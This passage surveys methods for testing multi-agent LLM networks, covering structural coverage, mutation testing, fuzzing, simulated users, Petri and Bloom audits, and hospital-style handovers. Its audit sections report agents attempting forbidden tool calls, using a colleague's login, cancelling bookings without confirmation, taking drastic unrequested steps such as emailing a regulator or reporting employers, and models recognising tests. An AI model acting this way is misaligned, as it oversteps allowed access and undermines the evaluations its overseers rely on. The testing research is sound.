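The tests therefore exercised 69% of the permitted tool links and 76% of the handoffs. (The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but the results for the individual networks add up to the totals in the table.)

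A missed link can have several causes. Coordinators sometimes chose another specialist with a similar role, and requests often failed to get through two handoffs in a row. Other misses were caused by the testing. One investment network accounts for 11 of the 20 missed tool links, many of them handoffs that the extractor had recorded as tools and the test program could not call. In the other networks, the tests used 32 of 41 permitted tool links, or 78%. Someone has to examine each miss before concluding that the network is at fault.

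For prohibitions, a lower count is better. In an agent network for social media, a request for recent viral posts led an agent to try to use web search, which it was not supposed to have. In a financial research network, some requests for a complete answer with verification led the planning agent to call the verifier's tools directly.

The test program offered agents tools from outside their own lists, as stubs that recorded each call and refused it. An agent in OpenAI's library normally sees only its own tools, so these 23 cases show what agents might do if someone gave them wider access by mistake. They do not show that the original programs would have allowed such calls.

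The count may also be too low. The airline network scored 0 of 4, but a request aimed at the seat-booking agent led triage to try the lookup tool, which triage is also not allowed to use. The program recorded this attempt but did not count it, because the request targeted a different pair.

The evaluation took about 11 hours and 3,637 calls to the request-writing model. The 12-agent network alone took more than five hours and 2,285 calls. Of all the obligations, prohibitions that agents obey take the most time and calls to test, because the loop stops early only if an agent breaks one.

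Kahani and Bagherzadeh also used the airline network to test how agents handle broken tools. They made each of the two tools return an error message in one experiment and garbled data in another. A test passed if the agent called the tool, the program didn't crash, and the customer received a proper reply without the raw error text. All four tests passed, even though the agent sometimes made up a plausible answer when the tool returned garbled data.

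### What a covered link leaves untested

Coverage shows that an agent used a link, not that the result was right. When the airline's lookup tool responds to a question about wifi on the plane by giving the number of seats, the link between the question-answering agent and its tool still counts as covered. Judging the answer requires a separate oracle. Kahani and Bagherzadeh accept this and recommend structural coverage as an addition to tests of quality.

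Prohibitions are harder to test. Under the definition, a recorded refusal would count as evidence, but the experiment counted only attempted calls, so the other 225 prohibitions are neither exercised nor shown to be safe. Even if the five attempts were independent samples of tempting requests, seeing no failures in five would still allow a failure rate of up to 45%, by the formula for runs without failures. For prohibitions that matter, it would be safer to block the call in ordinary code and test the block with a stub that makes the agent attempt the call.

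The requests may also be unlike anything a customer would write, since the model keeps rewording them until they trigger the link. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites this work for its idea of adequacy but adds that the tests should exercise the structure under realistic conditions.

Covering every handoff also doesn't ensure that a suite tests the order of events. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that a suite can exercise every intended tool call separately and still miss calls in the wrong order, unsafe intermediate states and failed recoveries. A modest extension would require tests for every possible pair of consecutive handoffs. The airline network has six such pairs. A suite could cover all four of the network's handoffs without testing, for example, a return from seat booking to triage followed by a handoff to question-answering.

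Bhardwaj goes further and measures coverage of whole paths, meaning sequences of actions and tool calls. Nobody can list all the possible paths, so Bhardwaj estimates their number with a formula that ecologists use for unseen species. If the tests have produced d different paths, of which f₁ occurred exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2f₂).

With 40 different paths, 12 of them seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimated total is 40 + 144/12 = 52 paths, so the tests have covered about 77% of them. The estimate includes only paths that similar requests would eventually produce, not those that would need a kind of request no tester thought of.

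### Whether fuller coverage catches more faults

Coverage matters mainly if test suites with higher coverage catch more faults. Researchers can check this with *mutation testing*. They make copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault. A test suite's *mutation score* is the share of mutants it detects.

In November 2026, Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the technique to the same ten networks in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*. They define 14 types of change to a network's declared structure. The changes remove, redirect, reverse or add a handoff; remove, redirect, rename or break a tool; lift, delete or add a prohibition; and remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions or clear one agent's instructions. The airline network yields 35 mutants. Across all ten networks, they tested 1,084 mutants in 29,601 agent runs, again with gpt-4.1-mini.

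A test could detect a mutant by three standards. A structural detection requires a change in which tools, blocked calls or handoffs appear in the trace. An outcome detection also counts changes in the order of steps and in whether the agent completed the task or gave up. A safety detection requires the mutant to complete a call that the original network forbids. Each test ran three times on each mutant, and at least two runs had to meet the standard.

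| Test suite | What it includes | Structural score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick check | Agents within two handoffs of the entry agent, and their permitted tools | 72% | 56% |
| Task tests | One test to reach each agent, and one tool per agent | 56% | 50% |
| Random sample | 10% of all obligations | 49% | 40% |
| Full suite | Every obligation | 100% | 100% |

Outcome scores were almost the same as structural scores. The safety scores were more worrying, because the three smaller suites missed 44% to 60% of the mutants in which a forbidden call could go through. Those suites contain no deliberate attempts to provoke such calls, except any that the random sample happened to include.

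The full suite's score is perfect by construction, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge, because a mutant counted only if some test in the full suite could detect it. Under the structural standard, this rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants. The full suite detected 91% of all 1,084, though some of the 101 may be harmless changes that no test should flag.

The smaller suites are also subsets of the full one, so they could not have done better. The researchers designed them as stand-ins for tests written by developers. The random suite caught almost half the mutants with roughly a tenth of the tests, so the full suite's advantage may come partly from its size. A fairer comparison would use an equally large collection of ordinary customer requests. The study shows how much a tester loses by skipping obligations, but not whether choosing tests by structure works better than running more of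 them.

One of the paper's most prominent results is that the smaller suites detected only 19% to 28% of the mutants that delete a prohibition. In those mutants, the prohibited tool remains unavailable to the agent, so no forbidden call can succeed. Missing such a change is therefore much less serious than missing one that makes the tool available.

Some detections are probably due to chance. If an unchanged agent departs from its usual trace in 20% of runs, at least two of three runs will depart from it about 10% of the time. Larger suites are likely to produce more of these false detections.

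Tests can cover code without detecting its faults. Xiong and colleagues planted faults in ordinary code that handles model output, and the developers' existing tests caught about 34% of them. About 38% were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault. Bhardwaj has also proposed mutations for prompts, tools, models and context, but had not published mutation scores as of March 2026.

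A suite's overall pass rate may not drop even when its tests exercise a broken link. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted seven defects in a single airline agent from a public benchmark. If b of a suite's N tests use the damaged part and passed before, their failures can lower the overall pass rate by at most b/N. One defect removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Only three of the 50 hand-written tests both needed the tool and had passed before, so their failures could lower the pass rate by at most 6 percentage points. All three failed, but total passes rose from 25 to 27 because more of the other tests happened to pass.

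The sample is small, and when Yadav reran the tests that involved the tool, the undamaged agent passed only 3 of 21 runs and the damaged agent passed none. The arithmetic still holds, so testers have a good reason to report a pass rate for each link as well as for the whole suite.

Another of Yadav's defects made the agent transfer every customer to a human. In the retail version of the experiment, none of the 48 hand-written tests was linked to transfers, so measured coverage of the defect was zero. The suite's pass rate nevertheless fell by 17 points. Testers who looked only at results for individual links would have missed this defect, so they need the overall pass rate too.

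### Routes and agents outside the graph

The coordination graph contains only what the extractor can recognise in the code. Two of the ten networks switched between agents in ordinary code, outside any declared handoff, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh had to translate those switches into handoffs before they could count them. Other frameworks declare their structure differently, and *Agentproof* (2026) describes extractors for four of them: LangGraph, Google ADK, AutoGen and CrewAI. Its LangGraph extractor relies partly on a name-based heuristic to classify nodes.

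Agents can also affect one another through shared data. In the airline network, the coordination graph doesn't connect the handoff that stores the flight number with the seat tool that needs it. If a developer deleted the line that stores the number, every structural test would still pass, because the stub that replaces the seat tool never checks for the number.

Richer graphs could narrow this gap. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes named slots of shared data in the graphs it extracts, and *AgentFlow* (2026) adds prompts, memory and the flow of data between agents. A tester could then require a test for each piece of data that one agent writes and another reads. Huo and colleagues also call for coverage of memory and side effects on the environment.

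These methods don't help a tester who has no source code. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, a tool that builds a graph from conversations alone. AgentEval usually holds 12 conversations with the agent, each up to six turns long. A language model then labels each reply with an activity, such as asking for confirmation, and the tool links two activities whenever one directly follows the other. For each activity, it generates tests that first replay the steps leading to that activity and then do something awkward, such as withdrawing a request at the last moment.

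On four customer-service agents, these tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checks per agent, such as confirming a cancellation or verifying an identity. When the researchers gave the model a summary of the graph but no activities to target, the tests covered two to seven fewer checks. In one test, the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. Across all experiments, the researchers manually checked 150 runs in which both the tool and a second model with access to the source code had reported a fault, and confirmed the fault in 86 of them.

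A graph of this kind describes what the agent does in conversation. When several agents share one chat window, the graph does not show which one wrote a reply, so it cannot replace the coordination graph for checking handoffs. It also omits anything the exploratory conversations never reached. Lin and colleagues measured this gap against a list of each agent's documented behaviours. The tests that replayed ordinary tasks covered 95% of the list for the airline agent but only 72% for the banking agent, even though the banking agent had more and longer exploratory conversations.

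## Using generative models to search for failures

Structural tests work through a finite list of links, but the conversations that could use those links are too many to list. Suppose an airline customer does one of ten things at each turn, such as giving a wrong confirmation number, changing the subject or asking for two seats at once. Six turns then allow a million different conversations, before counting differences in wording. Developers who write one or two tests by hand will miss nearly all of them.

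*Fuzzing* is automated testing that repeatedly varies inputs or settings to find failures. Older fuzzers change an input's bytes more or less at random. This works well for programs that read files, but Hui and colleagues found that in multi-agent applications it tends to cause formatting failures that end the agents' interaction early. A language model can instead write requests that are unusual but still readable.

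In some generated tests, the model plays an adversary who wants the agent to break a rule, such as a caller who asks to change another person's booking. In others, it plays an ordinary person who is vague, impatient or mistaken. It seems best to report the two kinds separately, because failures under deliberate pressure are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers will have trouble.

A search also can't measure how often a network fails, only show that a particular failure can happen. Fuzzers favour the kinds of test that have been productive so far, so their tests are not a random sample.

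### What a generator can vary

| What varies | Example in the airline network |
|---|---|
| The user's request | "I'd like to sit by the window" instead of "Change my seat to 12A" |
| A simulated user's behaviour over several turns | The customer accepts a seat, asks about baggage, then wants a different seat |
| A message to an inner agent | The conversation reaches seat booking without its first two messages |
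| A tool's reply | The seat tool returns an error, or confirms the wrong seat |
| Stored data or memory | The stored flight number belongs to an earlier trip |
| Model settings | A different company's model runs the triage agent |
| The order of agents | The question-answering agent speaks before triage |

The first two leave the network as it is, so a customer could in principle encounter any failure they reveal. The others change the network or its surroundings, so the tester has to ask whether the changed conditions ever occur in use.

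Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured what happens when messages inside a network are faulty. Their program intercepted messages in transit and dropped, delayed, duplicated or damaged them. It did this when an agent requested an action, when a tool or the environment returned a result, and when an agent passed evidence to another that would check it or make a decision. The study covered 100 tasks and more than 29,000 runs.

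Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of a problem. That share rose to 76% when part of a message's content was missing, presumably because an incomplete message can still read well and the next agent carries on.

The network's layout mattered more than the model. When evidence failed to arrive, a flat layout succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than a chain or a hierarchy, mainly because the receiving agents could get the evidence by another path. Faults at the two earlier points affected all three layouts about equally. Switching to the flat layout made 19% to 27% of the failed runs succeed, while switching models did so for less than 5%.

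These percentages describe what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. Lost messages are probably rare in a network like the airline's, which can run inside a single program. Incomplete messages are a more general worry, since an agent that summarises carelessly can leave out a fact even when the connection works.

Testers can disturb other parts of a network in much the same way. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes adjustable sets of faults for testing agents, based on failures typical of software in everyday use. It borrows from *chaos engineering*, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) plants faults in model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and marks each one in the trace so testers can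 tell planted faults from natural ones. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) presents U-Fuzz, which copies an agent's memory after a period of normal use and then varies either the memory or the question.

### FLARE

Hui and colleagues published FLARE, a fuzzer for multi-agent applications, in April 2026. It works on applications written with AutoGen, Microsoft's library for building agents, and needs their source code. It has five steps:

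1. **Write a specification.** A language model reads the code, prompts and settings, along with the rules of AutoGen itself. It writes down what each agent should do, which tools it should call, how the agents depend on one another and how a run should end.
2. **List behaviours and legal paths.** A second model lists what each agent might do. The list includes three kinds of misbehaviour: saying nothing for three turns, carrying on after the job is finished, and drifting off the task. The model also lists every order in which the agents may legitimately act.
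3. **Choose and change a seed.** A *seed* here is a starting test made up of a user's request, the model settings and an initial order of agents. FLARE picks a seed and one agent, and may change that agent's temperature, its model or both. If the application has no fixed order of agents, FLARE may change the order too.
4. **Run the test and measure coverage.** A model matches the log against the listed behaviours and paths. If the run covered something new, FLARE becomes more likely to choose that seed and that kind of change again. Otherwise it becomes less likely to.
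5. **Look for failures.** A "failure agent" compares a condensed log with the specification and reports anything that breaks it. A "judge agent" reviews each report. The two exchange messages until they agree or reach a limit.

The video-making application ShortsMaker shows why the specification matters. Its director agent can't end the run because no agent may speak twice in a row, so the agents loop without crashing. Under FLARE's specification, the director must end the run once the video exists, but the log shows that the agents kept going. The cause is in the application's normal settings, so an ordinary run would probably loop as well, but earlier tools had no way to recognise the loop as a failure.

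Hui and colleagues tested 16 AutoGen applications of 80 to 550 lines each. FLARE reported 61 failures, of which 56 were specific to agent behaviour and five were crashes.

| Type of failure | Number | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own task | 25 | 15 departures from instructions, 4 missing replies, 6 others |
| Use of tools | 16 | 7 tool errors, 5 calls never made, 4 calls that did not match the tool's specification |
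| Ending the run | 11 | 6 runs that reached the limit on rounds, 5 that broke the stopping rule |
| Order of agents | 4 | Agents speaking out of turn |
| Crash | 5 | Not analysed |

In one of the 25 task failures, an agent with instructions to analyse property listings in Rome processed listings for Milan.

Three older fuzzers found between two and six crashes each and no other failures. They can detect only crashes, so this comparison makes FLARE's search look better than it is. Both FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer, a tool designed to test the safety of single models, covered every normal behaviour on FLARE's list. With the misbehaviours included, LLM-Fuzzer covered 90% and FLARE 91%. FLARE had a clearer lead in legal paths, with 97% against 87% for the baselines. Most of its advantage in failures therefore probably comes from steps 1 and 5, which define and recognise a failure. Running the failure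 agent on the older tools' logs would show how much the search itself adds.

It is also unclear how many of the 56 failures are real, because Hui and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Two of the researchers independently checked the specifications and a third settled disagreements. They judged 61 of the 64 parts correct, but a model could still apply a correct specification wrongly to a log. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as FLARE's model, the number of agent-specific failures rose from 56 to 67. They attribute the increase to Gemini's better comprehension, but the extra reports could also include false alarms. The condensed log is another weak point because it keeps only the first, middle and last sentences of a long message.

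Results from other generated tests suggest that the missing figure matters. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models and not networks, human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 possible failures that automatic checks had flagged. Lin and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% for their black-box tester, but a model with access to the source code decided what counted as a false alarm. People confirmed only 86 of 150 faults that this model and the tester had agreed on. A developer who uses FLARE should therefore expect to read its reports rather than rely on the number of them.

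FLARE's changes may also cause failures that could not occur in the application as its users run it. If an agent fails only at a higher temperature or with another company's model, current users will never see the failure, though it may still be a useful warning for a developer who plans to switch models. Hui and colleagues do not say how many of the failures occur with the original settings, but a tester could find out by rerunning each failing test with those settings.

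FLARE never changes the user's request within the fuzzing loop, because a different request could have a different correct result and the specification might no longer apply. At the start, a model writes several requests from the application's documentation, so the tests cover more than one task. But FLARE never responds to a near-failure by making the request vaguer or having the user change their mind, and those variations probably matter most for the airline network.

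### Simulated users

A language model can supply that kind of variation by playing the customer. The tester gives the model a goal, such as moving to a window seat without paying extra, and the model answers the agent turn by turn. τ-bench, a widely used set of airline and retail tasks, works this way and checks the final state of a database to decide whether the agent succeeded.

Simulated customers seem too easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators as customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

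The conversations suggest why. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates up front, while people often began with something like a first name and a vague request. If a simulated customer in the airline network opens with a confirmation number and the desired seat, the seat-booking agent doesn't have to ask for either, so the test would pass even if that agent were bad at asking.

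Four models trained specifically to imitate people or play roles did not solve the problem. The agent did worse with them than with real people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions. A better prompt may not be enough either. In a trial of only 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits moved closer to human ones, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

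The choice of simulator can affect test results as much as a change to the agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. A developer who updates the simulator and the agent together could easily credit the agent for an improvement that came from a friendlier simulated customer.

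Seshadri and colleagues also chose 18 tasks and sorted them by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated conversations. In conversations with people in the United States, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulations, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three. They conclude that simulation makes hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Some of this is probably chance. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five times in a row in about 17% of cases (0.7⁵), so some of the tasks with five failures are likely to be easier than they look.

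The differences between groups of people are less likely to be due to chance. The agent succeeded in 51% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A tester who relies on one simulated customer with one style of writing could not discover this difference.

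Simulators are still useful for comparing many versions of a network cheaply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend following up by having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to check whether the versions still rank in the same order. An airline's developers would probably learn more from even 50 conversations with people than from another thousand simulated ones.

### Model-written audits

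An auditor is a model that tries to find out how another model behaves, whereas a simulated user normally has a job to get done. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for such audits. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation and what to look for. The auditor then creates the situation by writing the target model's system prompt, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target calls. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. Afterwards a third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

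The first release came with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic ran them on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Some results would have been hard to anticipate when writing a fixed list of tests. For example, models with broad permissions sometimes tried to report their fictional employers for acts that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

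Anthropic found that early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal or pressed the target repeatedly until it complied. In one set of tests, meant to show whether a target would report misconduct on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know, so the test became one of following hints. A developer should therefore read the auditor's messages before attributing a failure to the target.

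Petri is meant for exploration, and its scores mean little as absolute rates because they depend on which situations the researchers included. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. A model studies a description of the behaviour, invents situations that might bring it out, and plays the user and the tools in each one. A judge then scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The researchers used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, running three sets of 100 conversations for each combination.

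To check Bloom, its developers gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten ways and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order.

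Bloom's rates nevertheless depend on the turn limit and on which model plays the user. A conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out, so a longer limit gives the target more chances to fail. An altered model that became steadily more enthusiastic as it talked differed from the ordinary model by about six points when some models played the user, but by one point when GPT-5 did. Bloom's rates are best for comparing targets under identical settings, and Gupta and colleagues advise citing the settings with any rate.

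Both tools mainly test one model in an invented environment, so neither shows whether real handoffs work. To audit the airline network, a tester could still have the auditor play the customer, but let the real agents reply and pass work to one another. The tester could use Petri to search for surprising behaviour and Bloom to answer follow-up questions, such as how often the network changes a seat without confirmation. The judge would need the trace as well as the conversation, because the conversation with the customer doesn't show handoffs.

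### Realism and models' recognition of tests

Generated tests can be unrealistic enough for the target to detect signs of a test. It may then behave more carefully than it would with a real customer, which would make the results too favourable. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so the problem affects decisions about widely used models.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some are inherent in the test, because testing whether an agent misuses authority requires giving it authority. Others are mistakes in the test environment, such as tool results that contradict one another. Anthropic tried to remove these mistakes by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together, the two changes reduced stated suspicion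 among Claude models by a median of 47%.

The more realistic audits often placed the temptation later in the conversation and surrounded it with routine material. Some targets never noticed it, which partly explains why their scores for unrequested drastic action fell. A low score for bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the target behaves well unless the tester checks that it noticed the temptation.

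A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Researchers therefore use a second measure, the *realism win rate*. A judge model sees a test transcript beside a real one and picks the more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test, so a rate near 50% would mean the judge cannot tell them apart.

By this measure, Petri's audits are still far from realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make them more realistic with critique refinement. For each step of the conversation, the auditor drafts four messages or tool results. A copy of the target model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in pairs until one is left.

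| Target model | Win rate of ordinary Petri audits | Win rate with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The gains are large in relative terms, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still pick out the audit more than nine times in ten, and the other two targets could do so about three times in four. The figures may also slightly overstate the method's benefit, because copies of the same model chose the messages and then judged the result.

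Greater realism had a drawback here too, because the refined audits strayed further from what the seed instruction was meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5. They also brought out different behaviour, so a tester who used only the ordinary audits would have focused on the wrong problem in both models. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in ordinary audits largely because it took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in situations with blatant wrongdoing and no human to consult. The refined audits did not create such situations, and its score improved. Sonnet 4.6 scored worse in the refined audits because it more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work.

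Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to run longer ordinary audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30. The worst conversations from those audits contained more concerning behaviour than the refined ones but were less realistic. Longer audits are probably the better use of money for a developer who wants a list of possible problems to investigate, but the refined conversations are better evidence of how an agent behaves in normal use because they are more realistic.

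Another approach is to replace invented surroundings with real ones. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs the target inside the software that normally surrounds it. The target then sees its real system prompt and tool descriptions, according to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that took over Petri's development from Anthropic in May 2026. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' results. In coding tasks, Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but the rate with Dish was no higher than 3% for the other four models that Ahlqvist and colleagues tried. Network testers have an advantage here because they normally have the real prompts and tools.

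The most convincing tests so far begin with real conversations. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public records of people working with coding agents and cut each one at a natural point. An auditor then continued the conversation for up to three exchanges, steering it towards one of three situations. They ran 900 audits across three target models. In one situation, the agent's own login fails while a colleague's login is in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of every 100 audits, depending on the model.

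On a sample of 90 audits, the win rate was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the real sessions they came from. Petri audits built from scratch around the same situations had a win rate of 0.29. These rates come from a different judge and different real transcripts, so they are not comparable with those in the table. Only five of the 900 audits contained expressed doubt about whether the situation was real.

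The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge read the whole transcript, including the real part, and a long, real beginning could easily make a slightly artificial ending harder to notice. The 90 audits also started from only ten sessions, and nearly all the variation in their scores came from which session they started from. The target reads the same real beginning, though, so the method may work because the target also has trouble noticing the artificial ending.

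This technique should transfer well to networks. A tester could replay a recorded conversation up to the seat-booking agent, then have a model play the customer, who has second thoughts. The stubs need to look just as authentic. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, the target's output said that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". A stubbed seat tool that always returns confirmation number 123456 could reveal the test just as easily, and copying the format of real records would be an easy way to prevent this.

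## Testing the network as one would test a human organisation

Babak Hodjat, who leads AI research at Cognizant, thinks the methods companies use to run dependable organisations can also work for networks of agents. In the CXOTalk interview *Inside the Advanced AI Lab*, he grants that agents are black boxes but argues that people are too, and that companies have coped with this since industrialisation by giving each person a set of responsibilities within a larger organisation.

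In Tech Brew's *Cognizant's CTO of AI on how his lab is crafting generative AI*, Hodjat suggests writing an instruction into each agent's job description to record its steps and note any exceptions, as an employer can tell people to do. Such a record helps only if it matches what the agent did. In a video interview with the analyst firm HFS Research, Hodjat calls it naive to expect largely independent agents to work out their own coordination. He would register every agent, keep full access to its logs, release it gradually and audit it continuously, partly by having agents check other agents' work.

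Cognizant sells systems of this kind, so Hodjat has a commercial reason to present them as manageable. Cognizant also runs its own network of hundreds of agents. Hodjat says the network works quite effectively but gives no failure rates.

Most of this is management advice. To turn it into tests, a developer has to decide what input each practice needs and what result counts as a failure.

### Job descriptions and probation

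Hodjat's job description for an agent covers its task, what to expect from other agents and what to return to them. For the airline's seat-booking agent, it might contain four lines:

- *Task*: change the customer's seat.
- *Receives*: the conversation so far and a flight number.
- *Returns*: a confirmed seat, or the conversation with a reason for sending it back.
- *Refers to a person*: any customer who has lost the confirmation number.

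Each line gives the tester something to look for in the trace. The last line also settles a case that the airline's prompts don't.

A tester can compare the descriptions with one another before running any model. If the seat-booking agent expects a flight number, an upstream node has to supply one, and a test should check for it after every handoff, because the structural tests don't catch a lost flight number. Comparing descriptions works less well for finding conflicts between rules, such as the setting that kept ShortsMaker's director agent from ending its job.

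Clear descriptions seem to help the agents as well as the tester. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that the lead agent in Anthropic's research system had to learn to delegate like a good manager, giving subagents exact task descriptions and limits. Otherwise, the subagents duplicated one another's work or got lost in details.

The equivalent of an employee's probation is a staged release. At first, the seat-booking agent proposes each change and an employee approves it. After 300 consecutive proposals without a correction, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, and the agent can start to act alone for a small share of customers. Suppose the airline receives 2,000 seat requests a day and sends 5% of them to a new version. A fault that spoils one request in ten then affects about 10 customers a day instead of 200.

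The employee's approval also needs testing. In HFS Research's *Meet Babak, one of agentic's original inventors*, Hodjat warns that agents are right often enough to lull people into trusting them. The tester can mix some deliberately wrong proposals with the real ones and count how many the employee rejects. If the employee approves most of the wrong ones, the 300 clean approvals are very weak evidence that the agents' proposals were right.

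Unlike a human employee, an agent can have its underlying model replaced by its provider after it passes probation. The agent should therefore repeat probation with each new model version.

### Structured handovers

The best evidence from human organisations comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of each shift. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied a handover format called I-PASS, an acronym for its five elements. The format applies fairly directly to the airline.

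| Element | In a hospital | In the airline network |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | The flight leaves in two hours |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the current plan | The customer wants a window seat and has refused to pay extra |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Change the seat, then answer a question about baggage |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | If no window seat is free, offer an aisle seat |
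| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The seat-booking agent restates the request before acting |

Researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that train children's doctors, covering six months before the change and six months afterwards, at the same time of year. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Handovers took no longer than before.

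However, the study had no randomised control group, and Starmer and colleagues say it cannot firmly establish cause. Three of the nine hospitals saw no significant change in errors, although their handovers improved too. One hospital had an unusually large drop, and without it the overall fall in errors would be about 17%. Medication errors, which made up almost half the total at the start, did not fall significantly. The programme also included workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study cannot show how much the format itself contributed.

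Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues (2022) found in a later study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, that the share of spoken handovers with all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. Reported harm related to handovers fell by 47% across the study's 32 hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2022).

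Better handovers do not always lead to better results for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, followed surgical handovers for 18 months. Eight of nine handover elements improved, but readmissions and several complications showed no significant change. The study analysed 705 handovers, which may have been too few to detect a difference. Even so, a tester should not treat complete handoffs as evidence that customers get the right seats.

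Hospitals also struggle to keep staff to the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. A software developer can go further by giving each handoff required fields and having ordinary code refuse any handoff that leaves one empty. The code can't tell whether the contents are true, but the receiver's restatement can help with that. A tester can remove one fact from a handoff, such as the customer's refusal to pay extra, and check whether the sending agent notices that the restatement lacks it. That would address the incomplete messages that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found so hard to detect.

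Developers can also run an experiment that would be very hard to run in a hospital. They can replay the same 200 recorded conversations with free-text handoffs and with structured ones, then remove one field at a time to find out which fields matter.

### Audits of finished work

In an audit, a reviewer examines a random sample of finished work. For the airline, the reviewer would read the full trace of each sampled conversation and compare it with the job descriptions. Unlike fuzzing, an audit samples conversations with real customers, so it can estimate how often they encounter failures.

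Simple random samples, like tests that start at triage, contain few cases from rarely used agents. It is better to draw a separate sample for each agent and then weight the results by each agent's share of the traffic.

In the 2014 hospital study, nurses audited handovers by scoring a random sample of 432 written documents and 207 recordings. This was enough to detect an improvement in all 14 of the elements they looked for, but the result is uncertain because the nurses knew whether each handover came from before or after the change, which could have influenced their scores.

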